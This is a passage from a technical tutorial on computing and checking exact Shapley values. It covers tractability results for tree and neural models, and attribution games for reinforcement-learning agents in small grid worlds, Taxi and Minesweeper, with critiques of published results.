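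For example, suppose a leaf with output 6 requires $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The model reaches this leaf only for the coalition of the first two features. These features get 1 each, and the third gets −2 because adding it to that coalition moves the model off the leaf. Adding these scores over all leaves gives the baseline Shapley values, and averaging over many baselines gives the marginal ones. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and background inputs, not the number of coalitions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, the study of estimators mentioned earlier, used a tree algorithm to compute reference values for a 79-feature random forest, where enumeration would have required evaluating about $6 \times 10^{23}$ coalitions.

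### Which models have a fast exact method

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in that family.

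Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, classified several types of model by removal rule:

| Model | Baseline or marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single decision trees, sums of trees | Tractable | Tractable if features are independent; NP-hard if their distribution comes from a dataset |
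| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units, recurrent networks with ReLU units | Hard | Hard, even if features are independent |

The tractability results for baseline and marginal removal also hold for features generated by a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states that produces the data. Computing exact Shapley values with conditional removal is #P-hard for such features, even for a single tree. Whether a fast exact method exists can therefore depend on the choice between marginal and conditional removal.

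Some of these results build on earlier work. Marzouk and colleagues credit Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022) with showing that computing conditional values is NP-hard for decision trees when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features depend on one hidden class. They credit Arenas and colleagues (2023) with a fast method for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits with independent features.

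The proof for neural networks uses a larger version of the parliament example. In a vote with many parties of different sizes, it is hard to determine whether a given party can ever be decisive. Marzouk and colleagues build a network that takes each party as a feature and outputs the result of the vote. A party's Shapley value shows whether it is ever decisive, so a fast way to compute the value would also solve the voting problem.

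How we compute exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble depends on whether we explain the sum of the trees' outputs or their majority vote. For a sum, we can compute the Shapley values of each tree and add them. This doesn't work for a majority vote, which isn't linear in the trees' outputs. Marzouk and colleagues show that a majority vote can encode a logical formula, with one tree for each clause and enough trees that always vote no that the majority is yes only when every clause is satisfied. One feature's Shapley value is positive only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

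Computing exact Shapley values can also be computationally hard in games without a machine learning model. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) proves this for a knapsack game, where a coalition's payoff depends on whether its members' weights fit within a limit.

These theorems describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case, and they don't rule out exact computation in a grid world with four coalitions. Even a fairly large neural network game can be easy. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) avoids visiting every coalition by grouping them and calculating lower and upper bounds on the feature's marginal contribution in each group. Suppose one group contains the coalitions that include some second feature and another contains those that exclude it, so that each has half of the total Shapley weight. If the contribution is between 2 and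 3 in one group and between 0 and 1 in the other, the Shapley value must be between 1 and 2. The algorithm keeps splitting groups until the bounds on the Shapley value are close enough or meet.

With 100 background inputs, the standard enumeration software ran out of graphics memory above $2^{20}$ coalitions. The new method found exact values for games with up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, taking about five minutes at that size. In a game with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to put each value within 10% of the network's output, but it could not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. It also found exact values in 34 seconds for an image with 64 patches, and therefore $2^{64}$ coalitions. This was possible because the output was constant across many of those coalitions.

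The number of players does not reliably predict how hard the computation is. Boetius and colleagues could not get tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features. On a mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a piecewise linear network with ReLU units and 670 seconds for a network with smooth tanh units.

### Checking the reference values

A programming error can produce wrong values even when the method is exact. The simplest check is whether the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, as the efficiency axiom requires. This catches some wrong weights. If we gave every coalition equal weight in the parliament example, each party would get 1/2 and the total would be 1.5 instead of 1.

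A small discrepancy can be harmless rounding error, but only if rounding could plausibly produce an error of that size. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) separates rounding error from the error that integrated gradients makes by evaluating only a finite number of points on its path. It computes the integral exactly for a specially designed network, leaving a discrepancy of the size expected from 32-bit arithmetic.

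The sum can also be right when the individual scores are wrong. Swapping two features' scores doesn't change the sum. Estimating the scores from a few random joining orders doesn't change it either, because the contributions in any single order already add up to the full payoff.

Another check is to add a dummy feature that the model doesn't use and confirm that its score is zero. This works for baseline and marginal removal, but under conditional removal the dummy must also be independent of the other features. Otherwise it can get a nonzero score, as $x_2$ did in the earlier two-feature example. This check can't detect sampling error in estimates from random orders, because a dummy contributes nothing in any order. Sampling error is easier to detect with two interchangeable features, which should get identical scores but usually won't if the sample of orders is small.

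The strongest check is to compute the values again by a different method. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) does this for ten-player games in which each player is a group of training data. It fits simpler models, called surrogates, to the measured payoffs and calculates the surrogates' Shapley values with specialised code. Enumerating all 1,024 coalitions gave the same values to within about $10^{-14}$. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't show that the surrogates match the measured payoffs, which the study assesses separately.

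Likewise, in a grid world, two programs that share a faulty characteristic function will agree on the wrong Shapley values, so we should check some coalitions directly. The full coalition must give the model's actual output. Under marginal or conditional removal, the empty coalition must give the model's average output.

Researchers can also test their code on invented games before using it on real ones. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses games with 10 or 11 players, few enough to enumerate every coalition. One game's payoff is a weighted sum of the players present, and another's flattens out as that sum grows. The flattened game is the more useful test. In the weighted sum, a player contributes the same amount to every coalition, so code that weights coalitions incorrectly can still produce the right values.

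### A benchmark with additive, quadratic and softplus functions

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of function matters. The players are simulated agents, each described by five random numbers between −1 and 1, and the payoff is a function of all their numbers. The reference is the Aumann-Shapley value, which brings in all players together and gradually instead of one at a time. It can differ from the Shapley value. With a straight path, the calculation is the same as integrated gradients, with agents in place of features.

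The benchmark has three functions. The additive one is a weighted sum. The quadratic one contains squares and products of pairs of agents. The third applies softplus to a weighted sum. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$, is a smooth curve that is nearly flat for very negative $u$ and nearly straight for large positive $u$. The table shows the mean absolute error of four methods over five random seeds.

| Method | Additive | Quadratic | Softplus |
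|---|---|---|---|
| Path integral, 30 points | $1.15 \times 10^{-13}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-16}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Removing one agent at a time | $1.15 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.17 | 0.079 |
| Shapley, 200 sampled orders | $1.15 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.012 | 0.0068 |
| Banzhaf, 200 sampled coalitions | $1.15 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.012 | 0.0078 |

On the additive function, every method is correct up to rounding, as in the earlier capital forecast. On the quadratic function, removing one agent at a time does worst because it credits each pair's full interaction to both agents.

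Sampling causes the errors in the Shapley and Banzhaf estimates on the quadratic function. The Banzhaf value averages an agent's contributions with equal weight on every coalition. With a zero baseline, the Shapley, Banzhaf and Aumann-Shapley values are the same for this function, because each gives an agent its own squared terms and half of each product it shares with another agent. More samples would therefore bring both estimates closer to the reference. The sampled Shapley scores added up to the correct total to within $10^{-15}$ even though the individual scores were off by 0.012 on average, so passing the efficiency check is little evidence that sampling error is small.

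The softplus results are harder to interpret because the targets differ. Some of the sampled Shapley method's error of 0.0068 would remain even with unlimited samples, and the benchmark doesn't show how much.

The path integral's near-perfect scores are expected, since the reference uses the same definition. For the additive and quadratic functions, the slope along the path is constant or changes linearly, so the 30-point calculation is exact apart from rounding. The benchmark has no closed-form reference for softplus. It evaluates the same integral at 10,000 points instead, so the comparison tests whether 30 points are enough. This is a good test of the code and the numerical integration, but it doesn't test whether Aumann-Shapley values are the right attributions to use.

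### Exact values and sampled "ground truth"

Papers also use the term "ground truth" for values they estimate by sampling. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained a neural network to predict Shapley values from a table of inputs and a model's predictions, without running the model. To create training examples, they generated synthetic datasets, trained a small network on each, and computed Shapley values for that network's predictions.

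The ExplainerPFN paper calls these labels ground-truth Shapley values, but it computes them exactly only for datasets with few features and estimates the rest from sampled feature orders. It also varies the estimation method and the random seed so that ExplainerPFN does not learn the bias of any one method. The abstract describes the labels more accurately as "exact or near-exact".

This is reasonable for training, where random errors in the labels partly average out over hundreds of thousands of datasets. Reference values for testing need more care, because their errors count against the method being tested. How accurate they must be depends on the size of the errors we want to measure. On 11 real datasets, Fonseca and Stoyanovich compared ExplainerPFN with exact values for a random forest and found correlations from about 0.10 to 0.90. Small sampling errors in the reference values would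 hardly have changed those results. But reference values computed from 200 sampled orders would be too inaccurate to measure the path integral's softplus error of $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$.

Sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so reducing the quadratic benchmark's error from 0.012 to 0.0001 would take nearly three million orders instead of 200. When enumeration requires too much computation, guaranteed bounds like those of Boetius and colleagues are a better reference than a single sampled estimate because they show how large the remaining error could be.

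Exact labels still need a stated removal rule. Fonseca and Stoyanovich define Shapley values with conditional expectations but compute their labels with SHAP methods, which usually use marginal removal. If the labels use marginal removal, evaluating every coalition doesn't make them exact for the game the paper defines. Checking the sum of ExplainerPFN's final scores would not reveal the mismatch, because the last processing step divides any shortfall equally among the features so that the total is always correct.

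## Grid worlds in which every feature's contribution is known

In a small grid world we can list every state, work out how often the agent visits each one, and look up what the agent does there. Conditional removal needs only this information. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, used such environments to calculate what each feature contributes to an agent's decisions and rewards. Beechey and colleagues, who call the framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), extended the work in 2025.

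These studies used exact Shapley values to decide which game suits which question about an agent, not to score estimators such as KernelSHAP. They judged each game mainly by whether its scores matched intuition about the environment. Exact values help with this because they have no sampling error, so a surprising score must come from the game, a mistake in the calculation, or a faulty intuition.

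### Three games on the same features

The players in all three games are the features of one state $s$, such as the agent's row and column. The games differ in what the players divide:

- In the behaviour game, it is the probability that the agent takes a particular action $a$ in state $s$.
- In the outcome game, it is the expected return when the agent has to act on partial information in state $s$.
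- In the prediction game, it is an estimate of the expected return, made by the agent or by an observer.

All three use the conditional state distribution $p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)$. This is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given the values of the features in coalition $S$. To compute it, we take the share of time that the agent spends in each state, discard the states that don't match the known features, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The characteristic function of the behaviour game averages the policy over this distribution:

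$$v_{\text{beh}}(S) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Beechey and colleagues proved that, among all policies that see only the features in $S$, this average has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy. The prediction game averages the estimated returns $\hat V$ in the same way:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(S) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)\,\hat V(s')$$

The outcome game takes another step. It puts the averaged action probabilities into the agent and calculates the return that follows:

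$$v_{\text{out}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\bigl[G_t \mid s_t = s\bigr]$$

The policy $\mu_S$ uses the averaged probabilities in state $s$ and follows the original policy $\pi$ in every other state. Any change in return therefore comes from the features hidden from the agent in state $s$.

In one of the 2025 examples, a vehicle passes two junctions, each with a sign showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the destination adds 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to equally short routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the journey. Direction and distance have equal Shapley values throughout, so the table lists one number for both.

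| | Behaviour (the turn it takes) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not how well it does, so the features get credit for behaviour but not for outcome. At the second junction, a vehicle that can't see the sign guesses, so its expected return is 4, the average of 9 and −1. Either feature alone raises this to 9, and the two share the gain of 5. The prediction values are negative at the first junction because the sign shows that the vehicle has further to go than average.

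The vehicle only follows the arrows, but the distance gets half the credit because it also reveals which junction the vehicle has reached. The same effect gave credit to an unread feature under conditional removal. Beechey and colleagues accept this effect, partly because trained networks tend to use every available feature to some degree. Marginal removal would also create signs that don't exist, such as a left arrow with 10 miles, and they argue that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. *ReShap* (2026), a method for agents with many features and actions, also uses conditional removal.

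They also considered retraining the agent on each subset of features, but rejected this because the retrained agent would be solving a different problem and might not act like the original.

Each feature's behaviour and prediction values always average to zero over all states, weighted by how often the agent visits them, which is useful for checking code. The values of −0.25 and 0.25 in the prediction column are an example. For any coalition, the characteristic function has the same average over states as the original output, so the average marginal contribution is zero. In the outcome game, the averages can differ from zero, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether they are useful.

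Only the sum over coalitions is exact in the 2023 paper, although the paper describes all its Shapley values as exact. The team ran the agent to estimate how often it visits each state, and estimated returns from simulated episodes. In the 2025 version, they mostly calculated returns by value iteration, which computes them from the environment's rules. For the smallest grids, we can do the whole calculation by hand.

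### Gridworld-A by hand

Gridworld-A has two columns and three rows, and both cells in the top row are goals. States 1 and 2 are in the bottom row, and states 3 and 4 are above them. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching a goal adds 10, and rewards are not discounted. North is the best action in every state. The value of going north, which is the expected return from going north and then acting optimally, is 8 in states 1 and 2 and 9 in states 3 and 4. The agent spends equal time in the four states.

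In state 1, both coordinates are 1. If neither coordinate is known, the predicted return is 8.5, the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9. Learning $x = 1$ leaves states 1 and 3, whose average return is also 8.5. Learning $y = 1$ leaves states 1 and 2, whose average return is 8.

| Known features | Prediction | Outcome | Probability of North |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8 | 1 |
| $x$ | 8.5 | 8 | 1 |
| $y$ | 8 | 8 | 1 |
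| $x$ and $y$ | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of $y$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding $y$ lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. In the outcome game, the agent goes north whichever coordinates it observes, and its return is always 8, so both coordinates have Shapley values of zero.

The −0.5 is correct as a statement about prediction, since an observer who learns that the agent is in the bottom row should expect a lower return. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent does worse because it knows its row. Switching to marginal removal wouldn't prevent this misreading, because the two coordinates are independent in this grid, so marginal and conditional removal give the same predictions.

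Several earlier studies made this mistake on problems such as traffic signals and emergency control of power systems. They applied SHAP software to an agent's value function, which estimates its expected return from each state. Beechey and colleagues point out that this gives a marginal version of the prediction game, whose scores don't show which features help the agent perform well.

### Gridworld-B and the value of partial knowledge

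In Gridworld-B the best action depends on the state. The agent again starts in state 1 or 2, which are next to each other in the bottom row. From state 1 it has to go east to state 2, and from there north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. An optimal agent never visits the grid's fifth state. Since only half the episodes begin in state 1, the agent spends 1/7 of its time there and 2/7 in each of states 2, 3 and 4.

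Suppose the agent is in state 1 and knows neither coordinate. It goes east with probability 1/7 and north with probability 6/7. Going north leaves it in state 1, so it needs seven attempts on average to leave. Each attempt gives a reward of −1 and the return from state 2 is 7, so the expected return from state 1 is 7 − 7 = 0. If the agent knows only $y$, it could be in state 1 or 2, and it goes east with probability 1/3. It then needs three attempts on average, for an expected return of 7 − 3 = 4. If it knows $x$, it must be in state 1, so it goes east immediately for a return of 6.

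| Known features | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.83 |
| $x$ | 6 | 7 |
| $y$ | 4 | 6.5 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 6 | 7 |
| Shapley value of $x$ | 4 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value of $y$ | 2 | −0.17 |

In state 1, $x$ contributes exactly twice as much as $y$. In state 2, $y$ contributes negatively. Without any information, the agent goes north with probability 6/7, which is usually right. If it learns that it is in the bottom row, state 1 becomes more likely, and the probability of going north falls to 2/3. Knowing only the row is worse than knowing nothing, but it does no harm once the agent also knows $x$. In states 3 and 4, the coordinates make small and equal contributions.

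The 2023 paper also defines a global version of the outcome game, which hides the features in every state instead of just one. It calculates Shapley values for each starting state and averages them, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. The paper reports 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$, and presents this as matching the expectation that $x$ matters more.

These numbers appear to be wrong. The table below applies the published definition to the grid as the 2025 version describes it.

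| Starting state | Share of time | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | | 0.86 | 0.36 |

If we swap the weights of states 1 and 2, the averages become 1.43 and 0.64, so a mix-up of these two states is the likely cause. The local values aren't affected. Checking that $x$ has the larger global value, as expected, couldn't reveal the error, because $x$ has the larger value either way.

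### Gridworld-C and harmful mistakes

In Gridworld-C the best action is north, east or west, depending on the state. Beechey and colleagues used it to compare how features contribute to behaviour with how they contribute to outcome. In state 5, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of going north, the best action there. The two coordinates still have equal outcome values, because knowing $x$ also makes the agent more likely to go east, the worst action in that state.

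A similar problem occurs in state 2. Both coordinates contribute equally to the probability of the best action, but $y$ contributes more to the return, because knowing $x$ without $y$ makes the agent more likely to take the worst action. A behaviour explanation for one action doesn't show how the probabilities of the other actions change, and those changes affect the return because some wrong actions lower it more than others.

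The team said they had no intuition about these two states to compare with the scores. They also generated Gridworld-D, a ten-by-ten grid with 20 blocked cells, and found that outcome and prediction values differed persistently across its 80 states. The difference in Gridworld-A is therefore probably not just a result of its unusually simple policy, but this finding doesn't show which values are more useful.

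### Tic-Tac-Toe, Mastermind and dice

Gridworld-A has a constant policy, and the Tic-Tac-Toe example has a constant expected return. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the features are the nine squares, and the agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake. With optimal play every game ends in a draw, which has a return of 0. In the analysed position, the agent has to block a line that the opponent is about to complete.

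All nine squares get zero in the prediction game because the expected return is 0 in every position, so no square helps to predict it. In the outcome game, the two squares that the opponent has marked get the highest values, because an agent that can't see them may lose by failing to block. The outcome values are clearly better for someone who wants to know what the agent needs to notice.

In the 2025 version, the attributions for behaviour, outcome and prediction all differ in a simplified game of Mastermind. The agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. Its first guess is AA, and the clue shows that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets a large positive value for behaviour and for outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its value for prediction is negative because it leaves both AB and BA possible, whereas if no letter had been in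 the right place, the agent would have known that the code was BB.

Prediction values can still help someone learn what to change about the current state. In another example, the agent rolls two dice, may re-roll either or both, and gets a reward if the total is at least 10 when the game ends. In all 36 states, a die has a negative prediction value exactly when the optimal policy re-rolls it. This works because the agent can re-roll one die without affecting the other. Features in other environments are often harder to change separately.

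### Taxi

In the Taxi environment, the agent drives a taxi around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. The four features are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The agent loses 1 point for each action, gains 20 for a successful delivery, and loses a further 10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place.

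The 2023 paper covers two states. In the first, the passenger is still waiting, and the passenger's location contributes a lot to the return. The destination contributes negatively, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive towards the destination, which is a mistake before the pick-up. In the second state, the passenger is on board, and the passenger's location and the destination are both important.

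The paper also reported that $y$ contributes much more than $x$ in the first state, because knowing the taxi's row prevents a mistaken pickup. The taxi is in column 4, and an agent that knows this but not the row may think it has reached the passenger and try to pick them up, which carries a penalty of 10.

In 2025 the team reported that they had accidentally swapped the values of $x$ and $y$. In the corrected results, both coordinates contribute positively to the return, but $x$ contributes more. They say that the original discussion was "not entirely incorrect", which is partly fair, because knowing the row can prevent a bad pick-up when the column is already known. But that explains only one of $y$'s marginal contributions. With four features, $y$ can join eight different coalitions, and its Shapley value is an average over all of them.

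### Minesweeper

Minesweeper is the largest of these environments, with about 175,000 states. The agent opens squares on a four-by-four board that hides two mines. Each of the 16 squares is a feature, so there are 65,536 coalitions. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) measure the computation needed for an exact explanation as the number of coalitions times the number of states, which is about 11 billion here.

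The team analysed two successive boards. On the first, the visible numbers determine the location of one mine and leave two possible locations for the other. The agent then opens square (4, 2), and the number there shows where the second mine is. On both boards, (4, 2) has by far the largest outcome value. The team attributes this to (4, 2) being the only square that can determine the second mine's location.

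This explanation fits the second board but not the first, where (4, 2) is still closed and shows no number. On the first board, the more likely reason is that knowing the square is closed makes the agent more likely to open it, which is the best move. The team's own behaviour values support this, since knowing that a square is closed increased the probability of opening it.

The team used the same effect to explain another surprising result, the negative outcome values of the two closed squares that contain mines on the second board. They suspected that seeing these squares as closed made the agent more likely to open them and lose, and the behaviour values were again consistent with this. On the first board, however, the square with the known mine doesn't have a negative value, although seeing that it is closed also makes the agent more likely to open it. The hypothesis was reasonable but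 incomplete. The team found only by calculating more Shapley values that this information increases the probability of the best move much more.

### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, object that SVERL can't explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their alternative, Counterfactual Shapley Values, divides the difference between two actions. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The characteristic function compares the best action $a^*$ with an alternative:

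$$v_{\text{CD}}(S) = Q^S(s_S, a^*) - Q^S(s_S, a)$$

CD stands for counterfactual difference. $Q^S$ comes from a separate agent trained with only the features in $S$, which is the retraining approach that Beechey and colleagues rejected. A second function, ACD, averages the difference over the alternative actions. In its grid worlds, the team used versions that compare the values of the states that the actions lead to.

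The objection to SVERL is overstated, because a contrast between two actions may be easier to read than their separate scores but contains no new information. Shapley values are linear, so the score for a difference between two actions is the difference between their scores. In one state of a three-by-three grid, Shi and colleagues report ordinary Shapley values of (3.2, 7.8) for the best action and (3.2, 5.8) for the second best, and the counterfactual values are the difference, (0, 2). We could subtract SVERL's behaviour values for two actions in the same way.

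The best action in this grid, GridWorld-1, is always to move right, which changes the second coordinate, so Shi and colleagues expect that coordinate to matter more. Their ACD values fit this expectation, ranging from 2.1 to 3.7 for the second coordinate and from −0.8 to 0.4 for the first. The ordinary Shapley values for the best action also fit it, since the second coordinate has the higher value in all nine states. Shi and colleagues nevertheless call the ordinary values counter-intuitive because the first coordinate sometimes gets more credit. Their example is a state with values of 5.5 and 3.5, but their results table lists those values for the second-best action.

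Their results for the Taxi environment have a more serious problem. In one state, the taxi has reached the destination with the passenger on board, and the best action is to drop the passenger off. The ACD values are −1.3 and −0.4 for the taxi's coordinates, −0.02 for the passenger and 0.2 for the destination. Shi and colleagues plausibly conclude that the destination is crucial to the decision, but the four values add up to about −1.5. The efficiency axiom requires a total of at least 0, because the best action can't have a lower expected return than the average alternative and the paper sets the value of the empty coalition to 0. Either the Taxi calculation treats the empty coalition differently or the values are wrong.

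### How far intuition can judge a game

GridWorld-1 and Gridworld-A are nearly the same problem, since each has a single action that is best everywhere. Shi and colleagues expect the coordinate that this action changes to get most of the credit, while Beechey and colleagues expect neither coordinate to get any. Each team's preferred values match its expectation.

The second expectation has a stronger argument. An agent that always takes the same action doesn't need to know where it is, so hiding its coordinates can't affect its return. This follows from the rules of the environment and can be checked without Shapley values. In the counterfactual game, the coordinates get credit partly because the empty coalition has a value of 0. An agent trained without any features could still learn that moving right is better than the alternatives. If the empty coalition's value included this, the coordinates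 would have less credit to divide.

But the argument only applies if we want to know what information the agent needs. The outcome game credits a feature only for its effect on the agent's decisions, so a feature that affects the return in other ways can get zero. In Gridworld-A, the agent's row determines how far it has to go and therefore what return it gets, but the row's outcome value is 0. The prediction value of −0.5 is more helpful for explaining why the return is 8 rather than 9. We cannot learn much about the game from intuition until we have chosen the question.

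Even with the question fixed, intuition mostly gives us the signs and ranking of the contributions. The outcome game hides features every time the agent returns to the state, but we could reasonably hide them only on the first visit. In state 1 of Gridworld-B, this would change the values of $x$ and $y$ from 4 and 2 to about 0.762 and 0.095, so $x$ would contribute eight times as much as $y$ instead of twice. In state 2, $x$ would still have a positive value and $y$ a negative one. Both versions fit the team's intuitive analysis of these states equally well, so we can't use it to decide which ratio is right.

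Intuition is also much less reliable when people use it to explain scores they have already seen. The swapped Taxi values came with a plausible explanation that did not reveal the error. A fairer test would ask people to record their expected signs and rankings before the calculation. This would be easy in Gridworld-B, but hardly anyone could do it for the 16 squares of a Minesweeper board.

In the outcome game, we can check the value of any coalition without relying on intuition, by running the agent with the other features hidden and measuring its return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, recommend comparing types of explanation through user studies with objective measures of success, and the same approach would suit the choice between games. Researchers could, for example, give people the scores from one of the three games and measure how well those people predict the agent's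 next action or find a fault in its policy.

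## Scoring attribution methods in grid worlds and small games

Exact Shapley values can help us choose between games, and we can also use them to score attribution methods. Most of the tests below use games with 2 to 20 players.

### Shapley Integrated Gradients

Integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline, and it is often hard to justify a single one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, propose using many baselines, each built from a coalition. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients (SIG), has four steps:

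1. Draw a coalition size, then choose that many players at random.
2. Build a baseline in which those players keep their actual values and the others take a default value, such as zero.
3. Run integrated gradients from this baseline to the input.
4. Repeat for many coalitions and average the scores.

The path from a coalition to the full input is meant to approximate what each missing player would add by joining, but this means SIG estimates a different quantity from the Shapley value. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a default of zero, half the baselines are (0, 0), a quarter are (1, 0) and a quarter are (0, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0) and all of it to $x_1$ for the other two. With unlimited baselines, SIG gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$, which is halfway between integrated gradients from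 (0, 0), which gives 1 and 0, and the Shapley values of 1/2 each.

SIG also gets the size of the scores wrong, because a player already in the baseline gets zero from that baseline. In the two-investment forecast, each investment would get three quarters of its Shapley value. Liu and colleagues say they want only the relative sizes of the contributions, and acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't measure marginal contributions exactly.

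The published algorithm also seems to draw coalition sizes incorrectly. In the Shapley formula, every size from 0 to $n-1$ has the same total weight, and the team's proof that their sampling is unbiased relies on this. The algorithm instead draws each size in proportion to the weight of a single coalition of that size, ignoring that there are many more coalitions of medium size. With 12 players, about 45% of the baselines would be the plain default and another 45% would leave out just one player, so the result would be close to ordinary integrated gradients with a zero baseline. For the grid worlds, the team first drew 40% of all coalitions and then took baselines from those, so the mix of sizes may have been different.

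### A grid world whose players are steps

The test of SIG uses grids of 2×2 and 2×3 cells. Each player is a step, meaning a cell paired with an action taken there. The smaller grid has 12 steps and the larger has 20, which fits an agent that can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. A coalition $S$ is a set of available steps, and $v(S)$ is the highest total reward that any ordering of those steps achieves.

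The team used two reward rules. In the simpler one, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end cell, which gives +1. The other rule adds rewards after the first arrival, giving −0.5 for each step that doesn't reach the end cell and +1.5 for each step that does.

Integrated gradients needs a differentiable function, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate $v(S)$. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and its input is a list of zeros and ones marking which steps are present. The Shapley values hardly changed when the team recomputed them with the network in place of the reward rule, so errors in the imitation are unlikely to explain the results.

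Over ten runs, SIG had a higher average Spearman correlation with the exact values than integrated gradients with a zero, mean or random baseline. This was true for both grids and both reward rules, and SIG's scores also varied less between runs. The number of baselines and the share of coalitions sampled made little difference.

The test is better than one with an additive model because the steps interact. A step into the end cell, for example, may be useless without the step that leads up to it. A step's Shapley value measures how much its availability improves the best possible route, so the test doesn't evaluate explanations of an agent's policy. There is no trained agent, and the players are steps rather than features an agent observes, such as its row and column. The attribution methods are applied to a function with 12 or 20 binary inputs and use no other information about the grid.

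Binary inputs are also awkward for gradient methods. The network was trained on coalitions in which each step was either present or absent, but integrated gradients evaluates the network's gradient at points where steps are only partly present, say 40%. The reward rule doesn't define a value at those points, so the scores partly depend on how the network interpolates between present and absent.

The choice of competitors favours SIG. The exact values compare the full coalition with the empty one, as integrated gradients does with a zero baseline. Mean and random baselines use a different starting point, so their target differs from the exact values even without estimation error. KernelSHAP, or an average over random joining orders, would have been a better competitor because both estimate the Shapley value.

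SIG doesn't clearly save computation in the smaller grid either. The 12 steps form only 4,096 coalitions. The team used 200 baselines, which would require 4,200 gradient evaluations if integrated gradients evaluates 21 points on each path. SIG took 55 seconds on this grid, compared with under 5 seconds for each single-baseline version.

Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure errors in the size of SIG's attributions. This matches the team's stated aim, but it leaves open whether SIG could show a user that one step matters twice as much as another.

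The advantage also wasn't clear on a large image classifier. Across 500 photographs, deleting the pixels that SIG ranked highest had about the same effect as deleting those chosen with a zero or mean baseline. The team preferred SIG's heatmaps because they followed the outline of a bird more closely, but this is a judgement about what people expect to see.

### FastSVERL's learned models

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL, a method for explaining agents. It uses neural networks to approximate the Shapley values of SVERL's behaviour, outcome and prediction games, which avoids repeating the whole calculation for every state.

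The first network is a characteristic model, which estimates $v(S)$. In the behaviour game, its input is a state with each absent feature replaced by a value that never occurs in real states. Training minimises the squared error between its output and the agent's action probabilities. States that differ only in their absent features give the same input, so the error is smallest when the network outputs the average of the action probabilities over those states, which is the value of the characteristic function.

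A Shapley model then takes the full state and outputs a score $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\hat\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over states and over coalitions drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. Afterwards, FastSVERL divides any gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total equally among the features. Beechey and Şimşek prove that this gives exact Shapley values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution.

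The outcome game needs one more network, because the return depends on what happens after the agent acts on partial information. Each pair of a state and a coalition defines a separate learning problem, and FastSVERL handles them all with a single network that takes the state and the coalition as extra inputs. FastSVERL has no convergence proof for this network, which is normal for deep reinforcement learning.

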